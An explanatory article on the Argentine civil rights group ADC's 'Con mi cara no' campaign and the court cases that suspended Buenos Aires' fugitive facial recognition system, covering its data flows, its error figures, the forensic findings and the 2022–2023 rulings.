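# ADC, the "Con mi cara no" campaign and facial recognition in Buenos Aires

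## How the Buenos Aires system worked and how often it was wrong

The Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos (SRFP, "fugitive facial recognition system") compared faces on live camera images in the city of Buenos Aires with a list of people under arrest warrant. The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC), an Argentine civil rights organisation, campaigned against it under the slogan "Con mi cara no" ("Not with my face"). ADC also sued for a complete ban, but the city's highest court refused to hear the suit in March 2022. Another group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), brought the case that stopped the system, with the human rights organisation Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS) as co-claimant. A judge suspended the SRFP in April 2022, a court ruled it unconstitutional that September, and an appeal court upheld that ruling in April 2023, as Canal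 Abierto (2023) reported. The suspension was still in place when Amnesty International published *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026).

### From the warrant to the arrest

Diego Santilli, then deputy head of the city government, announced the system in early April 2019. According to El Cronista, he justified it by saying that some 30,000 people had warrants against them, that no one could remember thousands of faces, and that the city already had about 10,000 cameras on which to install the software.

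The process began when a judge anywhere in Argentina ordered an arrest or declared a defendant in default for failing to appear. The court reported the order to the Consulta Nacional de Rebeldías y Capturas (CONARC), a database that the national justice ministry runs. Each entry listed a name, an identity number, the type of case and the court, but had no photograph.

City officials explained the next step when the judge in ODIA's case inspected the police monitoring centre. Their answers are in the suspension ruling, *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. sobre otros procesos incidentales* (2022), by the Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 2, one of the city's administrative courts. At seven every morning, the city's servers collected the latest additions to and removals from CONARC. For each new entry, they sent the identity number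 to the Registro Nacional de las Personas (RENAPER), the national identity registry, which returned the photograph on file under that number. Gastón Navarro, the undersecretary for technology, told the judge that the exchange was automatic and that nobody could enter a number by hand. According to Amnesty International, however, a forensic examination later found 15,459 people in the search engine who were not in CONARC.

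The photographs made up the search list, which could hold 100,000 faces. The city had 300 licences, each letting the software run on one camera at a time. The police rotated the licences among cameras in the streets and underground stations, or moved them to cameras at mass events. The software needed cameras with 4K resolution, which made up about 80% of the city's 9,500 cameras at the time of the inspection.

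The software measured each face at 562 points according to the city (572 according to the ombudsman's office) and compared the result with the photographs on the list. When the similarity passed a threshold, which the city never specified to ADC, an alert appeared at the monitoring centre with both pictures and the details of the court case. A police operator then directed an officer to the spot. According to *#ConMiCaraNo* (2019), ADC's account of the city's replies to its information requests, officers in the street also received the alert on their phones through a Telegram channel. The officer stopped the person in view of the camera, checked their identity document and consulted the court, which ordered an arrest or a release.

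The list covered tens of thousands of people, but the software had to process everyone who walked past, because it could rule out a face only by locating it, turning it into measurements and comparing them with the entries. ODIA based much of its privacy argument on this, saying that the city took biometric data from everyone who crossed its cameras in order to find some 46,600 people. The city answered that the SRFP stored an image only when it matched an entry, and that it had no capacity to identify 45 million Argentines. Both positions appear in the appeal ruling, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2023), by the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC.

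The city's answer addresses the storage of faces but not their comparison. ODIA doubted even the claim about storage, because the city had licensed a finished program without its source code, so no official could verify what the program did with the faces. The city agreed that it did not own the code and that the developer would not reveal it.

### Contract, resolution and law

ADC found in the procurement records that the city published the contract terms on 3 April 2019 and on 22 April awarded the contract, without competitive bidding, to Danaide S.A., a Buenos Aires company, for US$1,511,300. The SRFP started on 24 April, three weeks after the terms were published. ODIA later told the court that such a timetable was illogical for a critical system. Danaide's product was called UltraIP, and its recognition component reportedly came from the Russian company NtechLab, according to Human Rights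 Watch's *Facial recognition system and children's rights* (2020), a letter to the city's mayor.

When the system launched, its legal basis was Resolution 398/19, an order of the city's Ministry of Justice and Security. Its annex, as summarised by the lawyer Romina Costa in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* (2023), allowed the police to use the SRFP to detect people in CONARC whom a court was seeking, and for "tasks" that prosecutors or courts requested. The police could not load images of anyone outside CONARC without a judge's order. The data from RENAPER had to be limited to people on the list, and the police had to destroy the data once the warrant lapsed. ADC objected to the word "tasks" because it left the purpose of the system open to interpretation.

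The city's legislature added the SRFP to the city's security law, Law 5688, only afterwards. It did so through Law 6339, passed on 22 October 2020 and published in the official gazette on 19 November. Law 6339 repeated the ban on loading data on people not listed in CONARC. It also provided for two other video analysis systems, a "preventive" one to spot set patterns in live images and a "forensic" one to search stored footage. According to Costa, Law 6588 of November 2022 declared both Law 6339 and Resolution 398/19 no longer in force.

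The SRFP was already off when the legislators voted. The city had suspended the contract from 15 April 2020 because face masks made recognition unreliable, so the system ran for just under a year.

### Three kinds of error

An SRFP alert could be wrong for three different reasons, and much of the dispute over the system's accuracy comes from counting only one of them.

In a wrong match, the software mistakes a passer-by for somebody on the list. The officer has a good chance of catching the error, because the name on the person's document differs from the name in the alert. The city said that officers then released the person on the spot within a few minutes.

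A wrong identity number is harder to catch. If a court clerk mistypes one digit, RENAPER returns the photograph of an unrelated citizen, and the software correctly recognises that citizen. A better algorithm makes the mistaken stop more likely, and checking the person's identity card doesn't reveal the error because its number matches the one in the alert. In June 2019 a man who works in computing wrote on Twitter that he had assumed his own stop was a false positive until the officer showed him the alert, which contained the photograph from his identity card.

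With an expired warrant, the person and the number are both right, but the court has lifted the order and CONARC still lists it.

In 2019, police mistakenly arrested Guillermo Ibarrola as he left a train station in the capital after a weekend away. They accused him of a robbery hundreds of miles away, in a place he had never visited. "It was a ..." he told local media, as quoted in The Japan Times (2024). He spent six days under arrest, Página/12 reported that August in an article that Human Rights Watch cites. Six days of checks would probably have revealed a mere resemblance, so a fault in the warrant data is the likelier cause.

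### What the figures count

The city released the first figures in response to ADC's information requests. It said the SRFP had identified 595 people between 24 April and 4 June 2019. In five cases, the alert concerned someone who was not in CONARC. In 263 cases, the warrant was no longer in force but the court had not removed it.

The police had no valid ground for 268 of the 595 stops, or 45%. Only five of these (0.8% of all stops) were wrong alerts in the narrow sense, and the other 263 made up 44.2% of all stops. The remaining 327 stops may include further mistakes. The city told ADC that a wrong identity number was the most frequent fault in CONARC, but gave no count of these errors.

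In the same reply the city put the system's accuracy at over 90%. ADC could not check this claim because the city did not supply the error rates. The six-week figures give 99% if the only test is whether the person was in CONARC, and 55% if the test is whether a court still wanted the person, so they do not confirm the claim either. Before the launch, the city tested the system on its own police and ministry staff, with varied lighting and camera angles and with glasses, caps and beards, but it published no results.

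An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. In a trial at a Berlin station in 2017 and 2018, which Human Rights Watch describes, the software wrongly flagged 0.34% of passers-by. ADC cites trials by London's Metropolitan Police in which 96% of the identifications were wrong. These results can be compatible because the first figure is a share of all passers-by and the second is a share of identifications. Very few people in a crowd are fugitives, so even a tiny error rate among all passers-by can produce more false alerts than true ones. The Buenos Aires underground carried over 1.4 million passengers a day, and an error rate of 0.01% across all of them would mean about 140 wrong alerts daily. The city's answers to ADC did not include the number of faces scanned, so nobody can calculate what share of passers-by the SRFP wrongly flagged.

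In an official note of 30 October 2019, the city reported 1,648 people handed over to the courts and 141 false positives. CELS, which cited the note in court, described the 141 as people with no warrant against them whom the police had detained because of a technological error. CELS listed them separately from the 1,648, while Canal Abierto included them in that total, so the share of false positives is 7.9% on CELS's count and 8.6% on Canal Abierto's. Both figures fit the claim of over 90% accuracy, but the 141 must leave out most expired warrants, since there had already been 263 of those by early June.

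ODIA arrived at a much worse figure. It divided the 1,648 people by 3,059 alerts and concluded that the SRFP was effective 53.87% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the result does not measure how often the software or the police were right. The alerts run to 15 August 2019 and the people to 30 October, so the calculation compares some six months of arrests with less than four months of alerts. Including alerts up to October would lower the share further. The city objected that one stop in front of a camera could set off several alerts for the same person, and that some alerts concerned people whom officers never reached. Adjusting for those alerts would raise the share.

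The city mainly argued in its defence that the faults lay in CONARC, a database it did not run. It told the court that the system had produced no false positives since adjustments in September 2019, and that any mistaken arrests after that came from faulty entries in CONARC. It also said that it had helped remove minor offences from the database, and that the SRFP had brought a total of 2,048 people before the courts.

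People could still be stopped because of errors in the records, even if the claim about September is true of wrong matches. In November 2019 the national criminal records registry, which manages CONARC, acknowledged that courts had issued warrants without any identity number, or with personal details that did not match RENAPER's. In August 2020 the city's ombudsman could not guarantee that the high rate of mistaken detentions had ended. The registry's director warned the court in November 2021 that false positives remained possible despite constant checks. In the suspension ruling, the judge at the Juzgado Nº 2 held that the city could not run a system that by law searched only for people in CONARC and then disclaim responsibility for its errors. The early figures support the judge's view, since 263 of the 268 groundless stops in the first six weeks came from out-of-date warrants, and no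 improvement in the software would have prevented them.

### Children on the list

CONARC also listed children, who should not have been in a public database. Human Rights Watch reviewed 28 archived versions from May 2017 to May 2020 and found at least 166 children, 63 of them accused of theft. The city had told ODIA that CONARC held no data on minors.

Children also run a greater risk of a wrong match. Human Rights Watch calculated from laboratory tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that NtechLab's algorithms falsely identified children aged 10 to 16 six times as often as adults aged 24 to 40. Those tests used posed photographs in good light, conditions not found in an underground station. The reference photographs increased the risk further, because Argentine law requires a new identity photograph only between the ages of five and eight and again at 14, and a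 child's face can change a great deal in between. The city had tested the software only on adults.

Joseph Cannataci, the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to privacy, had already given this warning on 17 May 2019, three weeks after the launch. At the end of a visit to Argentina, he told the government that its use of CONARC violated children's rights. The national justice ministry took the database off its open data portal in 2021, saying that publishing it conflicted with the data protection law.

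## ADC's information requests, campaign and lawsuit

ADC opposed new police surveillance powers in Buenos Aires before the SRFP existed. On 28 September 2018, it and ten other organisations, including CELS, wrote to the city's legislators to oppose a planned chapter of the criminal procedure code that would have allowed electronic surveillance in investigations. The legislators dropped the chapter to win agreement on other changes, according to *Nuevas tecnologías y derecho* (2023), a bulletin that the national public defender's office (MPD Argentina) prepared with ODIA. ADC also complained that the city had introduced surveillance balloons and automatic number-plate readers with little openness and no proper public debate.

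### Two information requests

ADC filed its first request on 4 April 2019, the day after the city announced the SRFP. One day later the Ministry of Justice and Security asked for more time, which moved the deadline to 14 May. ADC received the answers on 21 May, almost four weeks after the cameras began scanning.

The ministry said that Resolution 398/19 and its annex answered every question, but it added some detail on each point.

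| What ADC asked | What the city answered | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and purpose | Resolution 398/19 | Which "tasks" courts and prosecutors could request |
| Operator and databases | The police monitoring centre, using CONARC and RENAPER data; the police could not pass the files to other city authorities | How outsiders could check this |
| Error rates, racial and gender bias, technical audits | The ministry had run tests to reduce errors | The rates, and whether anyone had tested for bias or audited the software |
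| Impact on data protection and human rights | Officials had tried to maximise security benefits and minimise harm to rights | Whether anyone had carried out an assessment |
| Contract and cost | Outside the competence of the official who replied | Nothing, once ADC had searched the procurement records |
| Safeguards against misuse | Ordinary disciplinary rules for police and city staff | Any rules written for this system |

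The ministry sent ADC a copy of the contract file on 24 May, after ADC had found the award on its own. The ministry answered ADC's question about human rights by citing only its accuracy tests and its limits on data and staff access. It mentioned no impact assessment, which would have set out whose rights the system affected, how seriously, and whether a less intrusive method could do the same job.

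ADC filed a second request and published the city's answers on 16 July. In them, the city named the software and gave the first figures on mistaken stops. It also said that police treated an alert exactly like an emergency call, but it refused to hand over the protocols, saying they were for police use only. It declined to explain in detail how the algorithm worked or to release the source code, citing exceptions in the security law and in Law 104, the city's access to information law. It also withheld the error rates and the match threshold. With a lower threshold, police catch more fugitives but also stop more innocent people.

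The July answers also described the city's tests on its own staff. Such tests can show whether the software still recognises someone it is searching for when they wear a cap. They show much less about how often it mistakes a stranger for a fugitive, because a small group offers few chances for that error.

Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every hundred million pairs of faces. It compares each passer-by with some 46,600 photographs, so a million passers-by would produce about 466 false matches. For 200 employees the expected number is 0.09, so the test would most likely produce none. Human Rights Watch warned that error rates rise substantially when cameras in public places capture blurred and unposed faces. The city's changes of angle and lighting may have reproduced some of those conditions, but they could not make up for the small number of people tested.

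### The campaign

ADC first used "Con mi cara no" as the headline of the article in which it published the city's first answers, on 23 May 2019. It created a website under the same slogan in mid-December 2019 and announced it on 6 January 2020. According to ADC's *We have launched the website of the #ConMiCaraNo campaign* (2020), the site explained how facial recognition works, how the software collects and processes biometric data, what algorithms do and what risks follow, and described ADC's own work on the subject. ADC wanted to put these explanations in one place for people without technical knowledge.

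A bill on facial recognition reached the city's legislature in late July 2020, and ADC called on legislators to reject the technology for surveillance of public space, according to *Reconocimiento facial*, ADC's list of its posts on the subject. ADC warned that the reform would legitimise mass surveillance. The legislature still passed Law 6339 that October.

By March 2021, other parts of Argentina were also installing the technology. That month ADC added a "surveillance map" of current and planned uses across the country to the site. ADC said in its *Update of the #ConMiCaraNo campaign page* (2021) that it did this because defending rights in public places was not a matter for one city alone. The updated site also gave access to ADC's documents on biometric identification in Argentina and Latin America.

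ADC's research began before the SRFP. In 2017 ADC raised the country's first trial of biometric voter checks with the electoral chamber, which replied in October. It contributed to a regional study in 2020 and 2021, then published *Surveillance Technology in Argentina*, which also covered the arrival of facial recognition in the province of Salta and recommended rules for contracts between governments and suppliers. In November 2021 ADC asked RENAPER, which supplied the SRFP's photographs, to explain a large data breach.

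On 7 March 2022 ADC and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) held an online event on facial recognition in Argentina. Alejandro Segarra, ADC's head of strategic litigation, said at the event that at least six provinces were using the technology in public spaces to prevent crime. He added that Latin American governments generally did not apply the "tripartite test" to security measures. Under this test in human rights law, a measure must have a basis in law, be necessary and be proportionate.

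Segarra said the campaign demanded a total ban, "or at least an extremely limited use". ADC (2022) quoted him as saying of the ban, "This is not happening and is not going to happen". He hoped for "a moderate success" from ADC's legal actions. Even limited use would need cameras that scan everyone who passes, unless the police gave up live searches.

There is no evidence of how many people the campaign reached or persuaded. ADC's announcements of the site and its update give no visitor numbers, and they describe a source of information rather than a petition. Other organisations used ADC's research. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, referred readers of a report on facial recognition to the May 2019 article for the full request and answers. Chatham House, a British policy institute, relied on ADC for its account of where Argentine authorities had deployed or tested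 the technology by early 2021: the capital, Córdoba, Salta, Mendoza and the district of Tigre.

The Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC also used the title *Con mi cara no* for its 2025 report on cameras in Paraguay, which discusses Buenos Aires as a place that reversed course. The shared title does not establish that TEDIC took it from ADC.

### The declaratory action

At the end of October 2019, before the website opened, ADC sued the city over Resolution 398/19. It chose a declaratory action of unconstitutionality, which only the Superior Court can hear. ADC (2019) presented the case as part of more than 24 years of public interest litigation.

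In this procedure, the court strikes down a general rule if it conflicts with the city's constitution or the national one. *Acción declarativa de inconstitucionalidad* (Tadei and Ghirardi, 2018), a digest of the court's case law, collects opinions on how the procedure works. The claimant need not have suffered any harm, and a successful claim removes the rule for everybody. The court does not settle individual disputes or award a personal remedy. If it strikes down a law, rather than a ministry's order, the legislature has three months to keep the law in force by a two-thirds vote of the members present.

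ADC had brought declaratory actions before the Superior Court in the past. The court's minutes record a public hearing in one of them (Tribunal Superior de Justicia de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires, 2004), and minutes from 2005 and 2012 record hearings in two more.

The procedure suited ADC because it objected to the SRFP itself and had no particular mistaken arrest to challenge. It was less suited to ADC's aim of a complete ban on the city's security forces using facial recognition for surveillance. Striking out Resolution 398/19 would have removed the system's legal basis, but the city could have tried to replace it with a new rule. Whether the new rule survived would have depended on the court's reasons for striking out the first.

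ADC's *El reconocimiento facial para vigilancia no pertenece a nuestro espacio público*, its statement on the filing, called the technology disproportionate and said that it lacked a proper legal basis. ADC also objected that the city kept adding surveillance tools without assessing their necessity or their effect on rights, and without giving a say to the people who live and work there. Eduardo Ferreyra, a lawyer and policy analyst at ADC, developed these arguments in La Nación's *¿Es inconstitucional el reconocimiento facial porteño?*

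Ferreyra argued on grounds of legality that a law must expressly authorize any interference with fundamental rights. A ministry had introduced the SRFP by its own order, without debate by elected representatives or a public hearing. He added that the city's silence on error rates, discrimination and audits made the system very hard for citizens to evaluate.

On proportionality, ADC relied on Joseph Cannataci, the UN special rapporteur, who had weighed the privacy of millions of people in public spaces against a list of about 47,000 names. The list included people sought for minor offences, and nobody checked it carefully. Ferreyra argued that the better such a system is at identifying people, the more caution it calls for, because a government could later use it to profile people or discourage protest. He thought this danger was greater in Argentina, where public space is important for criticism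 because inequality is deep and the state responds poorly to social demands.

La Nación asked Ferreyra about a compromise proposed in The New York Times by two American law professors, Barry Friedman and Andrew Guthrie Ferguson. They had argued that police could use facial recognition if it worked equally well for people of any sex or ethnic origin, was used only for the gravest crimes and required a court order, with set penalties for misuse. The SRFP was not limited to grave crimes, since its list included lesser offences, and the city had published nothing to show that it was equally accurate for everyone. Ferreyra rejected the compromise. He did not believe that security forces could currently use the technology for surveillance while respecting rights, and he wanted the legislature to settle the matter in an open debate.

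These arguments lead to different remedies. A legislature can pass a missing law and a ministry can commission a missing assessment, after which the system could start again. Only the claim that scanning everyone is disproportionate, however well the city regulates it, supports a lasting ban. A year after the filing, elected representatives approved the SRFP through Law 6339, which weakened the legality argument but did not affect the proportionality argument.

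### The refusal of March 2022

On 23 March 2022, nearly two and a half years after ADC filed the suit, the Superior Court refused to admit it by three votes to two. ADC's *A missed opportunity to debate facial recognition in CABA* (2022) quotes both the majority and the dissent. The majority, Judges Santiago Otamendi, Inés Weinberg and Marcela De Langhe, held that ADC had not identified the rules it was challenging "with the clarity and precision" that the action requires, and had not explained why its objections amounted to a rigorous claim capable of defeating those rules.

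The quotations are brief and come from the losing side, so they may not fairly represent the majority's reasoning. The standard predates the case. According to Tadei and Ghirardi's digest, published four years earlier, a claim must, among other things, precisely name the challenged rules and the constitutional provisions they violate, and hypothetical objections are inadmissible. In a 2016 case, Weinberg had written that a claimant could not rely on a personal view of what a rule ought to say where the constitution prescribes nothing.

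The second reason is easier to understand. Several of ADC's public arguments concerned what the city had failed to do or disclose, and such facts matter little to a court that only compares one text with another. The first reason is more surprising, because ADC's statement on the filing named Resolution 398/19. However, a public statement doesn't have to be as precise as a legal claim, and the claim itself may have been less clear. ADC did not say whether the change of law in 2020 played any part.

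Judges Alicia Ruiz and Luis Lozano would have admitted the case. They thought ADC was challenging the rules in the abstract, as contrary to the rights it invoked, which is what the procedure is for. Both had taken similar positions before. Ruiz wrote in 2012 that this type of action was "altruistic" and let ordinary people take part in democratic debate about the law. Lozano explained in 2013 that it did not require a concrete injury. In ADC's case, both voted only to admit the action and did not declare the SRFP unconstitutional.

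The Superior Court therefore never ruled on facial recognition itself. ADC lost its chance of a public hearing on the subject, but the city did not get a ruling that the system was lawful, and other claimants could still challenge it by another route. ODIA had earlier faced the opposite problem. According to a later ruling in its case (Tribunal Superior de Justicia de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires, 2022), a judge dismissed ODIA's amparo at the outset in December 2020 because it challenged the rules in the abstract, and suggested that a declaratory action might be the proper channel.

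After its defeat, ADC said it would take individual violations of rights to the city's courts. In April 2022 it also joined CELS, ODIA, Amnesty International and Fundación Vía Libre, an Argentine digital rights group, in asking legislators to set up the oversight commission that Law 6339 required. ADC (2022) said the request followed news that the city had sought biometric data on more than 7.5 million people without explaining why. That August, ADC gave training on surveillance technology at a meeting of ombudsman's offices.

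The latest post about "Con mi cara no" in ADC's list is the report on the UCLA event of March 2022. ADC has continued to oppose surveillance in other settings. According to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina's expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*, ADC argues that Decree 941/2025 is unconstitutional. The national government used the decree to extend intelligence monitoring of public places on 31 December 2025.

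## The case that stopped the system

ODIA brought the case in 2020 as an amparo, a fast constitutional action against an act or omission that harms or threatens rights. It asked the court to strike down Resolution 398/19 and the articles of Law 6339 that cover the SRFP and the two other video analysis systems. Officials had earlier answered only part of ODIA's request for information about the SRFP, so ODIA had sued the city for the information and won at first instance.

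Two residents, Paula Castillejo Arias and Víctor Leopoldo Castillejo Rivero, joined as claimants in 2021, and CELS followed. The residents said they walked the city's streets every day and could face arrest for crimes they had not committed. CELS argued that the city had less harmful ways to find people under warrant, and that facial recognition made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin.

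Other groups took part as amici curiae, who give the court their opinion without being parties to the case. Judge Elena Liberatori, who decided the case in September 2022, listed the civil rights association ACIJ, the state workers' union ATE, the anti-repression group CORREPI, Derechos Digitales, Access Now and Fundación Vía Libre. ADC was neither a claimant nor an amicus.

### Why the courts heard ODIA

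The city's appeal court revived ODIA's amparo on 11 August 2021, eight months after the first judge had dismissed it as too abstract. In a passage that Liberatori later quoted, the appeal judges held that an ordinary judge could hear the case because ODIA alleged discrimination and harm to privacy and personal data, and was not merely attacking a general rule.

The city kept arguing that the claimants had suffered no harm that set them apart from other residents. Liberatori replied that the city's constitution lets any resident, and any organisation that defends collective rights, bring an amparo over discrimination or harm to such rights. The residents therefore did not need to show that police had stopped them.

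ADC and ODIA had both challenged the same ministry order, objecting to the scanning of everyone and to the lack of an impact assessment. Their cases differed mainly in what a judge could do. A declaratory action like ADC's concerns only the text of a rule, while in an amparo like ODIA's the judge examines what the authorities have done and can order them to hand over information. By the time the Superior Court refused ADC's action in March 2022, the judge in ODIA's case had already questioned city and national authorities and inspected the police monitoring centre.

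### Inspection, suspension and seizure

That judge was Roberto Gallardo, of the Juzgado Nº 2. ODIA had asked him to suspend the SRFP during the case. A prosecutor advised him that the evidence did not show an unreasonable restriction of rights, since the system held biometric data only on people in CONARC. Gallardo agreed that the evidence mattered and began collecting it himself.

The city tried to have the judge removed, complaining that he had ordered measures no party had requested, in search of "some loophole" that would allow a suspension. The appeal court rejected the attempt on 22 December 2021, holding that the city merely disagreed with his choice of evidence and had not shown that he was biased.

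Gallardo's inquiries produced mixed evidence about the system's usefulness. Most of the criminal courts whose answers Liberatori summarised had not used the SRFP or had no records of its use, while three called it useful or effective. These answers are weak evidence of how many fugitives the police found, because a court could receive a suspect without recording how the police had located them.

The ombudsman's office had tried to audit the system under an agreement signed in March 2020. According to the Cámara de Apelaciones, the ministry had reported 3,967 alerts between April and 22 December 2019. The ministry classed 1,829 as "identified", 365 as "detained" and 145 as false positives, which left 1,628, or 41%, without a category. The ombudsman asked what had happened in those cases, and the court found no sign of an answer by January 2022.

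The 145 false positives are also hard to reconcile with the city's claim that there had been none since September 2019. The city had reported 141 up to 30 October. If both figures measure the same thing, four more had occurred or come to light by late December.

At the inspection in November 2021, the security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, said the police searched only for people wanted by the courts. He described a request to look for a missing child who had probably taken a train into the city. A juvenile court judge had supported the request, but the ministry did not run the search because it could not find a lawful way to add a child to the system.

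On 7 April 2022 the claimants' lawyers went to the court to examine a list, from RENAPER's records, of the people whose data the ministry had requested. The residents' lawyer said he found himself and both of his clients on it, along with politicians, athletes and celebrities who were not in CONARC. The claimants asked Gallardo to suspend the SRFP and secure the evidence before the city learned of their request.

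On 11 April Gallardo ordered the city to suspend the SRFP but left its other video surveillance running. He sent the Policía de Seguridad Aeroportuaria (PSA), the federal airport police, to the monitoring centre and the ministry at two o'clock the next afternoon to copy all the system's data, by force if necessary. He kept the order secret until they had done so. CELS had asked for a federal force so that the city's police would not be investigating their own system.

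The city had already objected to a suspension. It argued that elected authorities should choose the tools for fighting crime, that nobody had shown imminent harm, that past errors did not invalidate the system, and that a suspension would endanger public security. Gallardo told the public that his order did not reduce security, because the city itself had reportedly switched the SRFP off during the pandemic.

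The order therefore kept the system from being restarted, as it was already off. A restart was a real possibility because D'Alessandro had said at the inspection that the ministry wanted to use the tool again once people stopped wearing masks. Gallardo also noted that the city had repealed its own 2020 resolution suspending the contract.

The Superior Court later removed Gallardo from the case, which passed to Liberatori at the Juzgado Nº 4. The evidence he had gathered stayed in the file, and she based her ruling on it.

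### What the forensic examination found

A PSA officer completed the forensic report on 8 July 2022. Two city police officers observed the work and wrote the report with him, so the city later found it hard to dispute. The main figures, as Liberatori reproduced them, measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 9,392,372 | Lines of data in RENAPER's record of the ministry's requests, from April 2019 to December 2021 |
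| 7,087,359 | Different identity numbers in those lines |
| 40,689 | Records of people in the SRFP's search engine |
| 7,414 | Identity numbers in the file used to request photographs for the SRFP, but not in CONARC's lists |
| 8,045 | Identity numbers in the search engine's table of people, but not in CONARC's lists |
| 356 | Records of people erased by hand from that table |

The first two figures count the ministry's requests for data, not the faces that the cameras looked for. CONARC held about 40,000 entries, so warrants cannot explain requests about seven million people. But RENAPER had a single connection with the ministry and did not record the purpose of each request, so some may have come from ordinary identity checks. Gallardo thought that police checks could not explain so many requests, or the presence of public figures on the list.

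A comparison in the forensic report helps to separate the two groups. It gives 7,049,057 identity numbers as the difference between RENAPER's records and the search engine's table of people. The wording places these numbers in the search engine, but its table has only 40,689 records, so they must have appeared only in RENAPER's records. Subtracting them from the 7,087,359 people whose data the ministry had requested leaves about 38,000 who were in both, or roughly one in 185.

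Liberatori treated the whole transfer as material for the SRFP, which these numbers do not fully support. The requests could still have been unlawful, because the city's agreement with RENAPER limited them to work for courts and prosecutors and to preventing and investigating crime.

The figure of 15,459 people searched for without a warrant also comes from Liberatori, who added 7,414 and 8,045. The two files belong to successive stages of one process, since the ministry used the first to obtain photographs for the search engine. A person missing from CONARC could appear in both, and she would then have counted them twice. The true number of people lies somewhere between 8,045 and 15,459. The lower figure is the better measure of who was in the search engine, and it is still a fifth of the records there. (The Cámara de Apelaciones gives 8,504 instead of 8,045, probably through a copying error,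 since the digits are the same.)

Some entries had clearly not come through the automatic process that officials described. The experts found 84 records marked "INTERPOL", none in CONARC, with photographs bearing the watermark of Peru's identity registry. For 46 of these people, the label was the only reason given for the search, and the records did not mention the judge's order that the law required.

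The SRFP normally removed people by disabling their records but keeping the records in the table. However, someone had deleted 356 records altogether, leaving gaps in the numbering, and had deleted 357 faces in the same way. Nobody can now check why those people were on the list.

The experts also could not trace every user. They found generic accounts with names such as "Admin", "Testing" and "temporal" that matched no real person. Separately, they listed 17 accounts with administrator rights. Liberatori wrote that none of the 17 could be linked to a person, but the experts had not said this, so some of the administrators may have been identifiable.

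The logs showed continuous use of the system until 22 March 2020 and occasional use until 12 December. D'Alessandro and the coordinator of the city's video surveillance had both told Gallardo that it had been off since April. The experts did not establish what the later activity was for.

The ombudsman had recorded the arrest of L.C.V., whom police stopped at Callao underground station in June 2019 over a 2002 armed robbery case. A court had apparently attached his identity number to someone else's warrant. Police held him for more than three hours, fingerprinted him and photographed him. Three years later, the experts found the face of a man with the same initials still on the search list, although no court was seeking him.

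### The ruling of September 2022

On 7 September 2022 Liberatori decided in the claimants' favour and made three main orders:

1. She declared Article 1 of Resolution 398/19 unconstitutional, because the city had introduced the SRFP without the legal safeguards for residents' personal rights.
2. She annulled everything the ministry had done with the SRFP without a verifiable court order.
3. She made any restart conditional on two working oversight bodies: the legislature's special commission on video surveillance and the ombudsman's office.

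Her main reason was that nobody had supervised the system. The legislature had created the commission by law but still had not set it up a year later, in November 2021. The ministry had not given the ombudsman the information needed for an audit, and its internal auditor had never examined the SRFP. The city had also not created the register of surveillance systems that the law required, and had not studied the effect on personal data before the launch.

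The city pointed to an audit by the University of La Plata. Liberatori replied that a university could not replace the bodies named in the law. The audit agreement dated from April 2021, two years after the launch, and the city had not produced the final report.

She linked this lack of supervision to the wrongful stops. In May 2019 police stopped a man at Retiro station over a warrant for someone with a different surname. The authorities received letters asking them to correct the mistake, but his identity number was still in CONARC that November. Another man told the ombudsman that police had detained him twice because of an error in the database. Liberatori considered such stops arbitrary detentions that violated the presumption of innocence.

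Liberatori wrote that the violation lay in the SRFP's premature introduction and its use in precarious conditions, not in the system "itself". She said that restarting it would require the missing register, a prior impact study and a public debate, but her formal orders mentioned only the two oversight bodies. It was therefore unclear how far the other requirements bound the city.

### The appeal of April 2023

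Both sides appealed, as did the public prosecutor. The city argued that Liberatori had violated the separation of powers by taking away a tool the government had chosen to fulfil its constitutional duty to provide security. The Cámara de Apelaciones answered on 28 April 2023 that judges may review whether any act of government is lawful. Liberatori had required the city to obey the rules that already governed the SRFP, and had not designed a security policy of her own.

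The city also defended its requests to RENAPER, arguing that an identity photograph is ordinary personal data and becomes biometric data only when software measures the face. This technical distinction is reasonable, but it does not explain why people outside CONARC were in the search engine. The appeal judges noted that the city had never justified the discrepancy and that its own police observers had not objected to the forensic report. They left Gallardo's criminal complaint about the data to the criminal courts.

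The claimants wanted more than Liberatori had granted. They also asked the court to strike down Law 6339 and to rule that no form of supervision could make the SRFP acceptable. The residents argued that even a perfectly accurate system would take data from millions of people to find some 30,000. CELS added that the forensic findings showed defects in the system itself as well as careless management.

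The appeal judges accepted that privacy extends to people in public places, but said the state may limit that privacy to prosecute crime if the measure is proportionate. A proportionate measure must suit a legitimate aim, have no less harmful alternative that is equally effective, and bring benefits that justify the harm.

The judges declined to apply that test to the SRFP. They said that striking down a law is a last resort and that legislators had approved this one by 39 votes to 20. They considered a total ban premature because the required supervision had never operated fully, so nobody knew whether it would prevent the errors and abuses. They added that the claimants could sue again if the oversight bodies found that the system violated constitutional rights.

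This reasoning is stronger on mistakes than on mass scanning. An auditor can find false matches, outdated warrants and illegal searches, and the city can then correct them, but the software must process every passer-by however well it is audited. On mass scanning, the court relied mainly on exceptions in the city's data protection law, which allow officials to collect data without consent for public functions. It noted that the claimants had not asked it to strike down those exceptions.

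The judges also narrowed the ruling they were upholding. Article 1 of Resolution 398/19 approved the "implementation" of the SRFP, and the judges cited the Real Academia Española's dictionary to show that the word means putting something into operation. In their view, Liberatori had condemned the authorities' conduct but had not found the system, or the rules that created it, unconstitutional.

The amparo gave ODIA and CELS the evidence that ADC's route could not provide, but it also made their victory depend on the city's conduct, which the city could correct. A successful declaratory action would have removed Resolution 398/19 however well the police behaved, but it would have left Law 6339 in place.

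The residents had also asked how many more people would have disappeared if the last military dictatorship had had such a system. The judges called the argument unfortunate and hypothetical, because an undemocratic government could misuse any public policy. They warned that judges would undermine democracy if they replaced elected authorities without a legal basis. The separation of powers was thus one reason they did not ban the SRFP, although it had not spared the city Liberatori's conditions.

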